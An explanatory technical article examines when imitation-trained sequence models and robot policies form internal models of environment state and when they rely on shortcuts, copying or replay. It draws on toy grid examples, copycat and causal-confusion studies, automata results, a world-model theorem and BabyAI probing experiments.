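# Surface statistics or a model of the state: when imitation-trained sequence models generalise and when they replay memorised actions

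## Three ways to predict the next action

Imitation training teaches a model to act by having it predict what a demonstrator did. A person or program performs a task many times, and each recorded run, called a demonstration, contains the instruction, the observations and the action taken at every step. Training adjusts a neural network until it gives high probability to the recorded actions. The network can then choose actions itself, and is called a policy. Roboticists usually call this method behavioural cloning. When the network has already learned from a large body of text or images, the method is commonly called supervised fine-tuning.

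Language models learn in much the same way. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats ordinary next-token prediction (a token is a word or part of a word) as behavioural cloning in which every token is an action. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both the pretraining and fine-tuning of large language models as mostly imitation.

Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, write the training objective for a policy that follows instructions as

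$$\max_\theta \; \log P_\theta(a_t \mid g, s_t, h_{t-1})$$

- $a_t$ is the action the demonstrator took at step $t$.
- $g$ is the instruction, the goal in words.
- $s_t$ is the layout of the environment at step $t$, as the model receives it.
- $h_{t-1}$ is the history, meaning every earlier layout and action.
- $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and $P_\theta$ for the probabilities the network computes with them.

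Training sums this quantity over all steps of all demonstrations. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a policy that gives probability 1 to every demonstrated action scores 0, the highest possible score. The score doesn't depend on how the network arrives at its probabilities, so a network that replays memorised actions can score as well as one that models the state.

### Terms

The state of an environment is the set of facts that, together with future actions, determine what can happen next. In a room with a few objects, the state might be the positions of the agent and each object. It doesn't include how the agent got there. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets a similar aim for a learned summary of the environment, which should reduce any amount of history to a single abstract state.

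An abstract state representation is activity inside a network that encodes the state in the same way whatever history led to it, and that the network uses to choose actions. A network might fail the first condition by encoding the agent's position differently after a left turn than after a right turn. It might fail the second by encoding the position consistently without using it to choose actions.

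Surface statistics are correlations between context and next action that held in the training data but need not reflect how the environment works. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the phrase in this sense in its study of a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. A shortcut is one of these correlations that a model relies on and that stops working when the situation changes. Replay is cruder, because the model produces a memorised action sequence, or moves to a memorised place, regardless of the current state.

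Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy example from image recognition. Their training pictures showed stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the top left or bottom right. Sorting by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location would work on these pictures and on new ones drawn the same way. A fully connected network learned to sort by location, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other corners.

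### A room with a grey key

The same thing can happen with actions. Suppose a room of five columns and five rows, with columns counted from the left and rows from the bottom. The agent can move one cell right, left, up or down, or stop. There are two kinds of demonstration:

1. The instruction is "go to the grey key". The key lies in the top right corner, and a blue ball lies halfway up the left wall.
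2. The instruction is "go to the blue ball". The ball lies in the top left corner, and there is no key.

In both kinds the agent starts in one of the nine cells in the middle of the room, so there are eighteen demonstrations. The demonstrator always moves sideways first, then up, then stops. From column 3, row 2, the route to the key is right, right, up, up, up, stop.

Now take three imaginary policies.

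The *sequence table* stores the eighteen demonstrations. It compares the instruction and the opening layout with its entries, picks the closest one and plays back the stored actions in order without checking the room again.

The *corner rule* uses one noun from the instruction. If the instruction names a key, the rule moves the agent right to the wall and then up to the wall. If it names a ball, the rule moves the agent left to the wall and then up to the wall. The rule uses the agent's position but ignores where the objects are.

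The *tracker* holds the agent's position and the position, type and colour of every object. It finds the object that matches the instruction, moves sideways to the object's column, then up or down to its row, and stops.

These policies are identical on the demonstrations. Each gives probability 1 to every recorded action, so each scores 0, the best possible value. More demonstrations of the same two kinds would add entries to the table but wouldn't change the corner rule or the tracker. Telling the policies apart requires changing the room, the words or the run.

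In the comparison below, the current layout is available at every step. In every test except the last, the agent starts at column 3, row 2, in the room with the key.

| Test | Sequence table | Corner rule | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key lies in the bottom right corner instead | Replays the old route and stops in the top right corner | Stops in the top right corner | Moves right, right, down, and reaches the key |
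| The instruction names the blue ball, and the room stays the same | Replays the route to the key if the layout decides the match, or a route to the top left corner if the words decide it | Stops in the top left corner | Reaches the ball on the left wall |
| A push moves the agent one cell down after its first move | Plays the remaining moves and stops one cell below the key | Reaches the key | Reaches the key |
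| The agent starts in the bottom left corner, eight moves away (the longest demonstration has six) | Replays the route from the nearest stored start and stops a row and a column short | Reaches the key | Reaches the key |

Moving the key does not distinguish the sequence table from the corner rule, since both end in the same empty corner. The push does distinguish them, but a policy can succeed after the push and on the long route without using the key's position. So success on a longer route is weak evidence that a policy has a model of the room, at least when the target is in its usual place.

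*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One test moved the object named in the instruction, and another changed the instruction to name a different object. When the instruction changed, some models still went to the place associated with the scene, and others went to where the newly named object had been in training. The table's second row shows the same split.

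The naming test also needs a room where the correct action depends on the instruction. BabyAI (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018), a grid world for studying instruction-following, has an introductory level with a single object in an empty room. An agent can solve this level without understanding any language, because that object is the only possible target.

### Real policies that resemble the imaginary ones

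Real policies can behave like the sequence table or the corner rule. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. A diffusion policy produces a sequence of robot movements by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. When the cup was between two or more of the demonstrated places, the arm repeated, almost exactly, the movement from one of the four nearest demonstrations, rather than the expected blend of neighbouring movements. When shown a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced a movement from its training data.

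He and colleagues then built an explicit lookup table that finds the closest training image and returns the actions stored with it. On fairly small datasets, it matched the diffusion policy in about a third of one percent of the computing time. They acknowledge that much larger datasets might lead to real generalisation over actions. These policies also periodically look up a new action sequence from the current camera image, which the imaginary table never does. A replaying policy of this kind could recover from some pushes, so the clear failure in the table above applies to the simplest form of replay.

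The corner rule has a counterpart too. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained a small vision-language-action model to pick up one of five objects, each of which appeared in only three of five regions of a table. The training set included every object and every region, but not every pairing. The model grasped the named object in 44% of trials on familiar pairings. On new pairings it never grasped the named object, though it still grasped something in 31% of trials. It had kept a fair amount of its grasping skill but could no longer pick out the right object, which suggests that it had tied each object's name to places rather than to its appearance.

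### Mixtures

A real network may mix these methods. Suppose a policy follows the tracker with probability $w$ and the corner rule with probability $1-w$. The two always agree on the eighteen demonstrations, so the mixture gives every recorded action probability 1 and the training objective is flat in $w$. If the key is then moved to the bottom right corner and the agent arrives at column 5, row 2, the tracker correctly moves down but the corner rule moves up. The probability of the correct move is therefore $w$, which the demonstrations do not determine.

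Something else must determine which solution the model learns, such as the network's architecture or how easily training finds each solution. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robot policies, defines shortcut learning as occurring when a predictive correlation is easier to learn than the intended rule.

Evidence suggests that trained networks can mix these methods. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) suggest that many networks may combine a model of the world with assorted heuristics, and cite the Othello network as a likely case. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that when language models were trained on data with some wrong answers, memorising those answers did not replace the general computation. On one reasoning task, the parts of the network that did the general computation appeared to be a subset of those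 involved in memorising. In one of the robot policies that Zhang and colleagues tested, visual information about the object's current position influenced the arm, but a tendency to move towards the old position was usually stronger. In familiar scenes both influences led the arm to the same spot, so nobody could have noticed that there were two.

So whether a policy models its environment rarely has a yes-or-no answer. We can ask how much of its behaviour a state representation explains, and in which situations.

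### Seeing the room and keeping track of it

The comparison above assumed that the policy receives the current layout at every step. In that case the tracker has almost nothing to track, because $s_t$ already contains the state. The policy only has to connect words to what is in view, by finding the cell that holds something grey and key-shaped and moving towards it. Researchers call this grounding. It can fail, as the robot examples show, but it does not require the policy to remember anything.

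The task changes if the policy receives the layout only once, at the start. The quantity to predict from becomes

$$P_\theta(a_t \mid g, s_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

with the first layout $s_1$ and the actions so far, and no $s_t$. Yun and colleagues call this the "blindfolded" setup and used it in BabyAI. In a grid where every move has a fixed effect, the opening layout and the list of actions determine the current layout, so the information is all there. But the policy has to work it out. From column 3, row 2, the actions right, right, up put the agent in column 5, row 3, and a policy that wants to choose the next move from the state must do that sum, or something equivalent to it. It still has to connect words to objects as well.

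Two of the tests now give different results. A blindfolded tracker that can't detect the push keeps computing from the wrong cell and stops one cell below the key, as the sequence table does. Failing that test is therefore evidence of replay only if the policy could detect the push.

The long route also becomes a harder test. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) describes state tracking as maintaining a hidden state under a sequence of updates $g_1, \dots, g_T$, where each $g$ is an update, not an instruction, and the answer is their combined effect $g_1 \circ g_2 \circ \cdots \circ g_T$. A recurrent network carries one internal state forward and must update it at each step. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, can look back over the whole sequence and recompute the answer each time. In the paper's experiments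 on simple arithmetic tasks, transformers tended to learn a separate solution for each sequence length, and practice at one length helped little, or even hurt, at another. A blindfolded transformer could therefore track the state correctly for up to six moves and fail at eight, which would look like the sequence table's failure but have a different cause.

Large current models have some of the same difficulty. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems by kind of update: setting a value once, overwriting it, changing it in a way that depends on its old value, and swapping values between variables. Leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI handled the first two kinds well, but their accuracy fell sharply on the other two as the sequences grew. Tracking the heading of a BabyAI agent requires the third kind, because the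 agent turns left or right through four directions and each new heading depends on the last. But the benchmark allows up to 64,000 updates, and failures on very long sequences are poor evidence about a route of eight moves.

### Tests, probes and interventions

A held-out test evaluates a policy on layouts, objects or instructions that the experimenter kept out of training. In a simple example from *MESA* (2026), a set of robot tasks, the target objects start on one half of the table in training and on the other half in evaluation. The value of such a test depends on what the experimenter withheld. For example, a strict table of sequences would fail on new starting cells in the middle of the grey-key room, but the corner rule would still work.

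A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as the agent's column and row, from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds on new examples, the activity contains that fact in a recoverable form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, cautions that this alone does not show that the network uses the fact when it decides. It is also unsurprising that a probe can recover the layout from a policy that has just received it as input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore speak of a learned model only if an equally simple classifier cannot read the same fact directly from the input. This is one reason the blindfolded setup is useful.

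In an intervention, researchers change the network's internal activity or connections and observe whether its actions change accordingly. In the grey-key room, they would leave the real key in the top right corner and alter the activity until the probe reads "bottom right". If the agent then moves down on reaching the right wall, the encoded key position influences its moves. If it still moves up, either the network was not using that encoding or the edit missed another copy of the same information.

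## Theory: when good imitation does and does not require a model of the environment

The grey-key room already contains most of the case against treating a good imitation score as evidence of a model. Written out in full, this sceptical argument has four premises:

1. The training objective rewards only a match with the demonstrated action.
2. Several functions match the demonstrations equally well, or nearly so.
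3. Training may settle on a function that uses correlations in the demonstrations instead of the state.
4. Such a function fails when the correlations break.

If all four hold, low error on recorded demonstrations is weak evidence that a policy models its environment, even when the recordings are new to it. The policy may still have a model, since the tracker also gets a perfect score and training might find it.

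### Which premises are empirical

The premise about the objective needs no experiment, because the formula rewards nothing else. An example from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, makes the consequence clear. A car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a policy trained on recordings can predict braking very well from the light. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) puts the problem in symbols:

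$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) \approx 1, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = P(\text{brake}) \ll 1$$

Here $do$ means that someone switches the light on from outside, which would give the driver no reason to brake. Behavioural cloning fits the probability on the left, but safe driving depends on the one on the right.

For a fixed set of demonstrations, whether several functions fit equally well is a mathematical question, but the answer depends on what people recorded. The eighteen demonstrations fit both the corner rule and the tracker. Demonstrations with the key in many different cells could distinguish the two, though a large enough sequence table would still fit them. In robot datasets, one measure of the risk of learning the wrong function is how much information irrelevant features, such as the camera angle, carry about the task.

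Only experiments can show what a network learns from training, so this premise needs evidence for each kind of network and dataset. Some evidence supports the sceptic. For example, models trained on taxi routes can choose legal turns almost every time without having learned a coherent street map.

The last premise is nearly true by definition, but whether the correlations break in practice is another empirical question. De Haan and colleagues gave a reason to expect them to break in imitation learning even when the environment stays the same. The demonstrator's actions led to each new observation in the recordings, but once the policy takes over, its own actions do. A policy that brakes only when the brake indicator light is on won't brake for a pedestrian, so the light stays off and the policy still doesn't brake.

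This failure, known as causal confusion, occurs when the policy treats something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action as the cause of that action. In the terms of *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), the hazard on the road is a hidden confounder because it leads to both the braking and the light.

### Copying the last action

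De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to a policy's input in simulated control tasks and Atari games. In the games, they drew it on the screen as a small number. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out pairs of observations and actions. But the policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy given the extra number predicted actions in held-out recordings better but played worse.

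They also reported figures from an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used a near-photorealistic video game to compare a policy that received the car's past positions with one that did not. The policy with the history had lower error on held-out recordings (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989). But when it drove the car, it covered only a little over half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions as the policy without the history.

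Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argued that many of these failures occur because the policy works out its previous action from the history and repeats it, which they called the copycat problem. Their motivating example is a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that always repeats the last action mispredicts the driver only once, when the light changes, but if it drives the car itself, it never moves off.

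A policy can achieve a low training loss by copying the previous action. Suppose the recording has 100 steps and one change of action. A policy that gives probability 0.99 to repeating the last action and 0.01 to changing it has an average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct action) of about 0.056 per step, compared with 0.693 for guessing between the two actions at random. Copying therefore removes about 92% of the loss without using the traffic light. A policy that used the light would have an even lower loss, but only one step in a hundred rewards it for doing so. The two policies are therefore nearly tied, whereas the tie in the grey-key room was exact.

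Wen and colleagues expected policies to copy past actions when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and past actions are easy to recover from the history. They looked for copying in six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose bodies include a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They hid the velocities, so a policy needed at least two observations to work out how fast the body was moving, and they gave each policy the latest two.

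To measure copying, they trained a separate small network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone, once for the expert's runs and once for the policy's. If the policy was copying its past actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and in all six tasks they were. For the hopper, the prediction error on the policy's runs was about an eighth of the error on the expert's. The policy tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward in the tasks where its actions were most predictable compared with the expert's. Some policies for the half-cheetah, a running body, never started to move.

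Predictable actions alone don't prove that a policy is copying its previous action, since a clumsy policy might also move monotonously. Wen and colleagues' remedy gives better evidence. It adds an adversary, a second network trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal summary of what it has seen. Training adjusts the summary to make the adversary fail. The adversary also receives the correct next action, so training removes only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't also contain.

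With the adversary, the hopper policy's error on held-out expert actions rose about tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948, but its average reward more than doubled, from 293 to 683. Choosing the policy with the lower error would therefore have meant choosing the worse policy. The full method, which also limits how much information the summary can hold, reached an average reward of 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert.

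History still helped in these tasks, although copying reduced the benefit. Policies that saw a single observation, and so could not infer velocity, scored lower on average in five of the six.

### What later work did about copying

Wen and colleagues' remedy brought little improvement when policies took images as input. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, using CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. In 69% of the steps in their 100 hours of recorded driving, the steering and acceleration hardly changed, so a copycat policy could closely match most of the data by repeating the previous action.

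The method splits the policy in two. The first part takes the history as input and learns to predict how much the action will change, so training does little to make it keep the previous action itself. The second part chooses the action from the current image and the features learned by the first. In dense traffic, in the town and weather used for training, the new policy completed 52 runs on average, compared with 34 for the ordinary policy with history, 31 for the adversarial method and 13 for a policy with only the current image.

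Chuang and colleagues also took moments when the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep driving, and replaced all the past images with copies of the current one. This made the car appear to have been standing still. A policy that responds to the road should still drive on, because nothing in these scenes required it to stop. The ordinary policy stopped in 41% of cases and the new one in 16%. This is more direct evidence of copying than predictable actions are, because only the apparent past changed.

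More recent work suggests that how much long histories hurt a policy depends heavily on the amount of data and the architecture. For *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies. In two of the tasks that need no memory, long histories lowered success when demonstrations were scarce, but the gap shrank with more demonstrations. In a third, lifting an object, long histories did no harm at any amount of data. One common architecture largely failed with long histories, which may explain some of the earlier pessimism about them.

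They also set a task that needs memory, in which the robot pushes a block to the centre and then returns it to where it started. Policies with long histories failed mostly at the pushing, and those that managed it usually returned the block to the right place. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting to small datasets, and add that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies. Wen and colleagues made a different diagnosis for their own policies, which predicted held-out expert actions well.

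Besides the risk of copying, a long history introduces irrelevant patterns over time that are unrelated to past actions, according to *BPP* (2026), which selects key moments from a robot's history. Most imitation-trained robot policies still avoid the problem by using no history or only one or two frames, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026). That removes much of the opportunity to copy, but the policy then can't keep track of anything that has been out of view for longer than that.

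### Computing the state without updating it step by step

The sceptical argument contrasts correlations with the state. It is tempting to add that a network which models the state must update it after every action. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that this isn't so. They studied automata, which are systems with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them:

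$$q_t = f(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after step $t$ and $\sigma_t$ is the input at that step. The obvious way to find $q_{100}$ is to apply the rule 100 times. A transformer usually has far fewer than 100 layers, so it can't do one update per layer.

A transformer can instead combine the inputs, each of which acts as a function from old states to new ones. One layer can merge neighbouring pairs of these functions, the next can merge pairs of the results, and so on, so a sequence of 100 inputs takes about seven rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that every automaton has a solution with depth proportional to $\log T$, where $T$ is the sequence length. For a large class of automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length. Tracking every rearrangement of five objects falls outside this class, and no fixed depth would suffice unless a widely believed conjecture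 in complexity theory is false.

Tracking movement along a line of cells with a wall at each end takes only two layers. For example, an agent in the grey-key room starts in column 3 and tries to move right three times, then left once. Simple addition gives column 5, but the wall blocks the third move, so the agent ends in column 4. The two-layer solution finds the last time the agent was at a wall (column 5, after the third move) and adds up only the moves since then, which gives column 4 without working out each position in turn.

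Liu and colleagues call such solutions shortcuts because they use few layers, not because they depend on unreliable correlations. A shallow solution can give the right state for every sequence of the length it covers.

They then trained transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences. Memorisation can't explain this, because training used at most a million sequences out of at least $2^{100}$ possible ones. In the networks trained on a line of cells, some attention patterns picked out the most recent wall, much as the two-layer solution does.

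The same networks became less accurate when the inputs differed from those in training. One of the automata tracks parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even). A step-by-step solution flips a bit at each 1 and works for any sequence. A transformer can instead count the 1s and look up whether the count is odd or even, which works only for counts it has learned. In training, each input was a 1 with probability one half, so a sequence of 100 inputs had about 50 ones, and a million such sequences would almost certainly include none with 80. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they made 1s more or less common, and fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network kept perfect accuracy on both tests.

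So a shallow solution can be exact in theory, but the one training finds is only partly complete. The network depends on having seen enough different counts, even though the count isn't part of the state. Liu and colleagues fixed this by having the transformer write down intermediate states and attend mainly to recent ones. It then learned a step-by-step solution and passed both tests.

A policy that computes the state in this way can therefore fail on unfamiliar counts as well as unfamiliar lengths, even when it isn't replaying memorised actions. However, the experiments were easier for transformers than imitation is, because the training data gave the correct state at every step, while demonstrations give only actions. Transformers still did very well when Liu and colleagues supplied only partial information about the state, such as whether the agent was at a wall. But when the training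 data revealed the state at only some steps, transformers could fail where a recurrent network succeeded.

### When an agent must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what must be true of an agent that can achieve many different goals, rather than what training produces. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This is a model of how the environment changes, which is more than a record of its current state.

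Their main theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state, and always takes the same action given the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each to be met now, at the next step or eventually. It can also offer a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
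- The agent does nearly as well as possible on every goal up to some depth $n$.

The last assumption is the regret bound. For a policy $\pi$ and every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$, it requires

$$P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi')$$

The number $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall below that of the best possible policy. With $\delta = 0.2$, if the best policy achieves a goal 50% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

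Given all this, the policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability. Write $p$ for the true probability of a transition and $\hat p$ for the estimate. Then, for goals deeper than a single step,

$$\text{distance between } \hat p \text{ and } p \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)\,(n-1)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, with $\delta = 0.2$, the error is at most about 0.08 for goals of depth 101 and 0.008 for goals of depth 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it keeps its failure rate below some fixed $\delta < 1$ on long enough goals. If a transition always or never happens, the right-hand side is zero and the procedure recovers its probability exactly.

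The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the floor is slippery, and the "right" action moves the agent one cell to the right 70% of the time. The researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. Both require it to return to the same cell and try "right" ten times. One option requires the first action to be $a$ and the move to succeed at most $k$ times. The other requires a different first action, $b$, and more than $k$ successes, so the agent's first action shows which option it is pursuing.

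The researcher then raises $k$ step by step. At $k = 6$, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so an optimal agent takes $b$. At $k = 7$, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it takes $a$. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of $(7 - \tfrac{1}{2})/10 = 0.65$, close to the true 0.7. More attempts give a finer estimate but require deeper goals, since $n$ attempts need a depth of $2n+1$. An agent with $\delta$ above zero may switch a little too early or too late, which adds to the error. For each transition, the proof uses only about as many goals as there are attempts, so the agent doesn't have to master every possible goal.

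Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents got better at long goals. Because these agents planned with an explicit learned model, the experiment tests whether the procedure can extract a model from behaviour alone. It can't show that other kinds of training produce one.

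Their second theorem concerns agents that look only one step ahead, pursuing goals that their next action must achieve. Even if such an agent does this perfectly, we cannot infer any limits on the transition probabilities from its policy. The agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. For example, if all actions in an environment have the same effect, every choice is optimal whatever that effect is, so the agent's choices carry no information about it.

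Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the main theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see the whole state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. After the first action, the agent in the proof can achieve its goals optimally by moving at random, because it has unlimited time to return to the right cell. It therefore needs knowledge of the world only to choose between the two bets. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result also fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because an agent that sees nothing can then be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

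### Why the theorem and the sceptical argument are compatible

The theorem is that broad competence implies a model, and the sceptical argument is that a good score on demonstrations is not enough to show one. These claims are compatible because a good score does not guarantee broad competence. The corner rule has a perfect score, but if the key is in the bottom right corner, it reaches the key with probability 0, while the best policy does so with probability 1. The regret bound then holds only for $\delta = 1$, which makes the denominator of the error bound zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee. It also gives none for an imitator that succeeds only near its demonstrations.

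The theorem about one-step goals doesn't automatically apply to imitators just because they are trained to predict one action at a time. It concerns the goals an agent can achieve, however the agent was trained. A policy that imitates a far-sighted demonstrator might learn to achieve distant goals. If it reliably achieved enough of them, the main theorem would apply and the policy would have to contain a model.

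A policy can also fail the theorem's conditions and still have a model. The tracker represents where everything is and what each move does, but it only accepts instructions to go to an object, so it couldn't be tested with the bets. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can miss such a model, for example in an agent that has a good model but plans badly with it. They also stress that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Finding out whether a network uses a representation of the state to choose its actions still requires examining its internals.

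## Grid worlds with held-out objects, places and commands

Grid worlds suit this kind of study because the experimenter knows the exact state at every step and can check a probe's output against it. The experimenter can also leave any object, place or phrase out of the demonstrations, then test the policy on cases where replaying memorised actions should fail.

### Navigating blindfolded

Yun and colleagues did both in BabyAI. In its GoToLocal level, the agent is in a single room with eight objects and must reach the one named in the instruction, such as "go to the grey key". The grid is eight by eight including the walls, leaving 36 cells to move in. A harder level, MiniBossLevel, divides a nine-by-nine grid into four rooms with lockable doors. One instruction there can require the agent to open a door and then put a key next to a ball.

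BabyAI normally shows the agent only part of the grid (Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues). Yun and colleagues instead gave their models the type and colour of whatever occupied each cell. BabyAI's built-in scripted expert produced a million successful demonstrations for each level, and a six-layer transformer learned to predict the expert's actions.

They trained a full model, which received the current layout at every step, and a blindfolded one, which received it only at the start.

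Tracking the agent is harder here than in the grey-key room because its position depends on the order of its turns and moves. Suppose it stands at column 3, row 2, facing right. The actions forward, turn left, forward take it to column 4, row 3. If it turns left first and then moves forward twice, it reaches column 3, row 4. Both sequences contain one turn and two moves, so a network that only counted actions would get at least one of the positions wrong.

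Blindfolding the model in every training example gave it too little information to learn what the words in the instructions meant. Yun and colleagues therefore also showed it the layout just before the agent completed the task in half of the training examples. That layout connects the instruction to a place in the room. It also shows where a sequence of actions has led, so the model had some direct evidence of how actions change the agent's position. In the tests, it received only the opening layout.

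### What the test withheld

A million demonstrations might cover a large share of all possible GoToLocal rooms, so a random test could have repeated much of the training data. Yun and colleagues instead withheld some combinations from training. The level's six colours and three types of object make 18 kinds of target, and the test had six tasks for each.

| Kinds of target | In the demonstrations | Test tasks |
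|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never appear | 18 |
| 12 | Appear everywhere except one quarter of the room | 72 |
| 3 | Appear anywhere | 18 |

A run counted as a success if the agent completed the task within 64 steps. Averaged over three training runs each, the blindfolded model performed competitively with the full model, and both did far better than random moves. The room has only 36 cells, so an agent might often find the right object within 64 steps just by wandering from one object to another. Yun and colleagues therefore also counted the steps in successful runs, and the blindfolded model was competitive on that measure too.

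Losing sight of the room therefore lowered the model's success rate only a little. The result is less informative about new combinations, because the success rate pools all 108 tasks. Only 18 of them name a kind of object missing from training. If the test targets were spread evenly around the room, about 18 of the 72 tasks in the middle row would have put the target in the withheld quarter. A policy that failed all 36 of these tasks could still complete two-thirds of the test.

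The withheld quarter is also a milder test than it sounds, because three kinds of object could lie there during training, so the demonstrations included routes into it. If the expert's targets were evenly spread over the 15 kinds and the four quarters, roughly 50,000 of the million demonstrations ended there. To pass, the policy doesn't need new kinds of route, but it must go to a familiar object in a place where that object never lay during training. A rule that ties names to places would fail.

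In MiniBossLevel, which has many more possible tasks, Yun and colleagues drew 512 test tasks at random, excluding only those that repeated a training task or layout. The blindfolded model succeeded less often there than the full model, but far more often than random moves.

Success on unfamiliar layouts doesn't necessarily require tracking the state. *MiniGrid Goal-Reaching*, an anonymous supplementary web page, reports that a transformer reached 94% of test goals on maps kept out of its training data. The model received the map, the agent's position and the goal as inputs.

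### What the probes recovered

The blindfolded model succeeded without seeing the room, which suggests that it worked out where it was. To check, Yun and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the layout after each action from the network's activity at that action. They left out the first step because the blindfolded model still receives the true layout there.

The table gives their results for GoToLocal. The first row is plain accuracy, and the others are mean average precision, a score out of 100 that counts every type or colour equally so that the many empty cells don't dominate. For each measure, the scores come from the network's best-performing layer.

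| What the probe reads | Copying the opening layout | Untrained network | Blindfolded model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's cell | 7.4 | 10.2 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| Object types, whole board | 82.2 | 24.4 | 64.4 | 56.6 |
| Object colours, whole board | 80.1 | 19.7 | 67.4 | 48.5 |
| Object types, 3 × 3 cells around the agent | 39.8 | 47.8 | 75.2 | 84.4 |
| Object colours, 3 × 3 cells around the agent | 23.2 | 31.8 | 75.1 | 83.4 |

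The result is clearest for the agent's position. A probe on the blindfolded model identified it correctly 99.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% for always guessing the starting cell, so the network's activity changed with the agent's movements.

The blindfolded model's whole-board score of 64.4 is far above an untrained network's, but well below the 82.2 achieved by copying the opening layout. Copying works well because only the agent moves in GoToLocal. The network only had to remember the objects' positions, not update them, and the probe recovered them imperfectly. These scores are therefore no evidence that the model tracked changes across the board.

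The cells around the agent are a better test of tracking, because reading them requires both the agent's current position and the objects near it. On this test, the blindfolded model does much better than copying, which does badly. As another baseline, Yun and colleagues trained a probe on the blindfolded model's encoding of the opening layout, before the transformer had combined it with any actions. This probe identified the agent's cell 26.6% of the time and scored 46.6 for nearby object types, so most of the information about the current surroundings came from the transformer's processing.

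The blindfolded model tracked the agent's position almost perfectly and the agent's surroundings fairly well. These facts matter most for the next move, since an adjacent cell might hold an obstacle or the target.

The full model was similarly selective. Its encoding of the current layout scored 78.7 for colours across the whole grid before the transformer and 48.5 after it. For colours near the agent, the score hardly changed, from 84.7 to 83.4. The network seems to have discarded much of the information about distant cells. A policy can evidently represent only the parts of the state that its task requires, and a probe for the complete layout will then understate how well the policy tracks those parts.

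In MiniBossLevel, where doors open and objects can move, the blindfolded model still encoded the agent's cell with 99.0% accuracy. But for colours near the agent it scored only 47.1, compared with 35.2 for an untrained network and 71.9 for the full model. The evidence that the model tracks its surroundings is therefore weaker in this level, where more can change.

### Training without the instructions

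Yun and colleagues also trained both models without instructions. Such a model isn't given the expert's destination, but it can still learn to predict many of the expert's actions.

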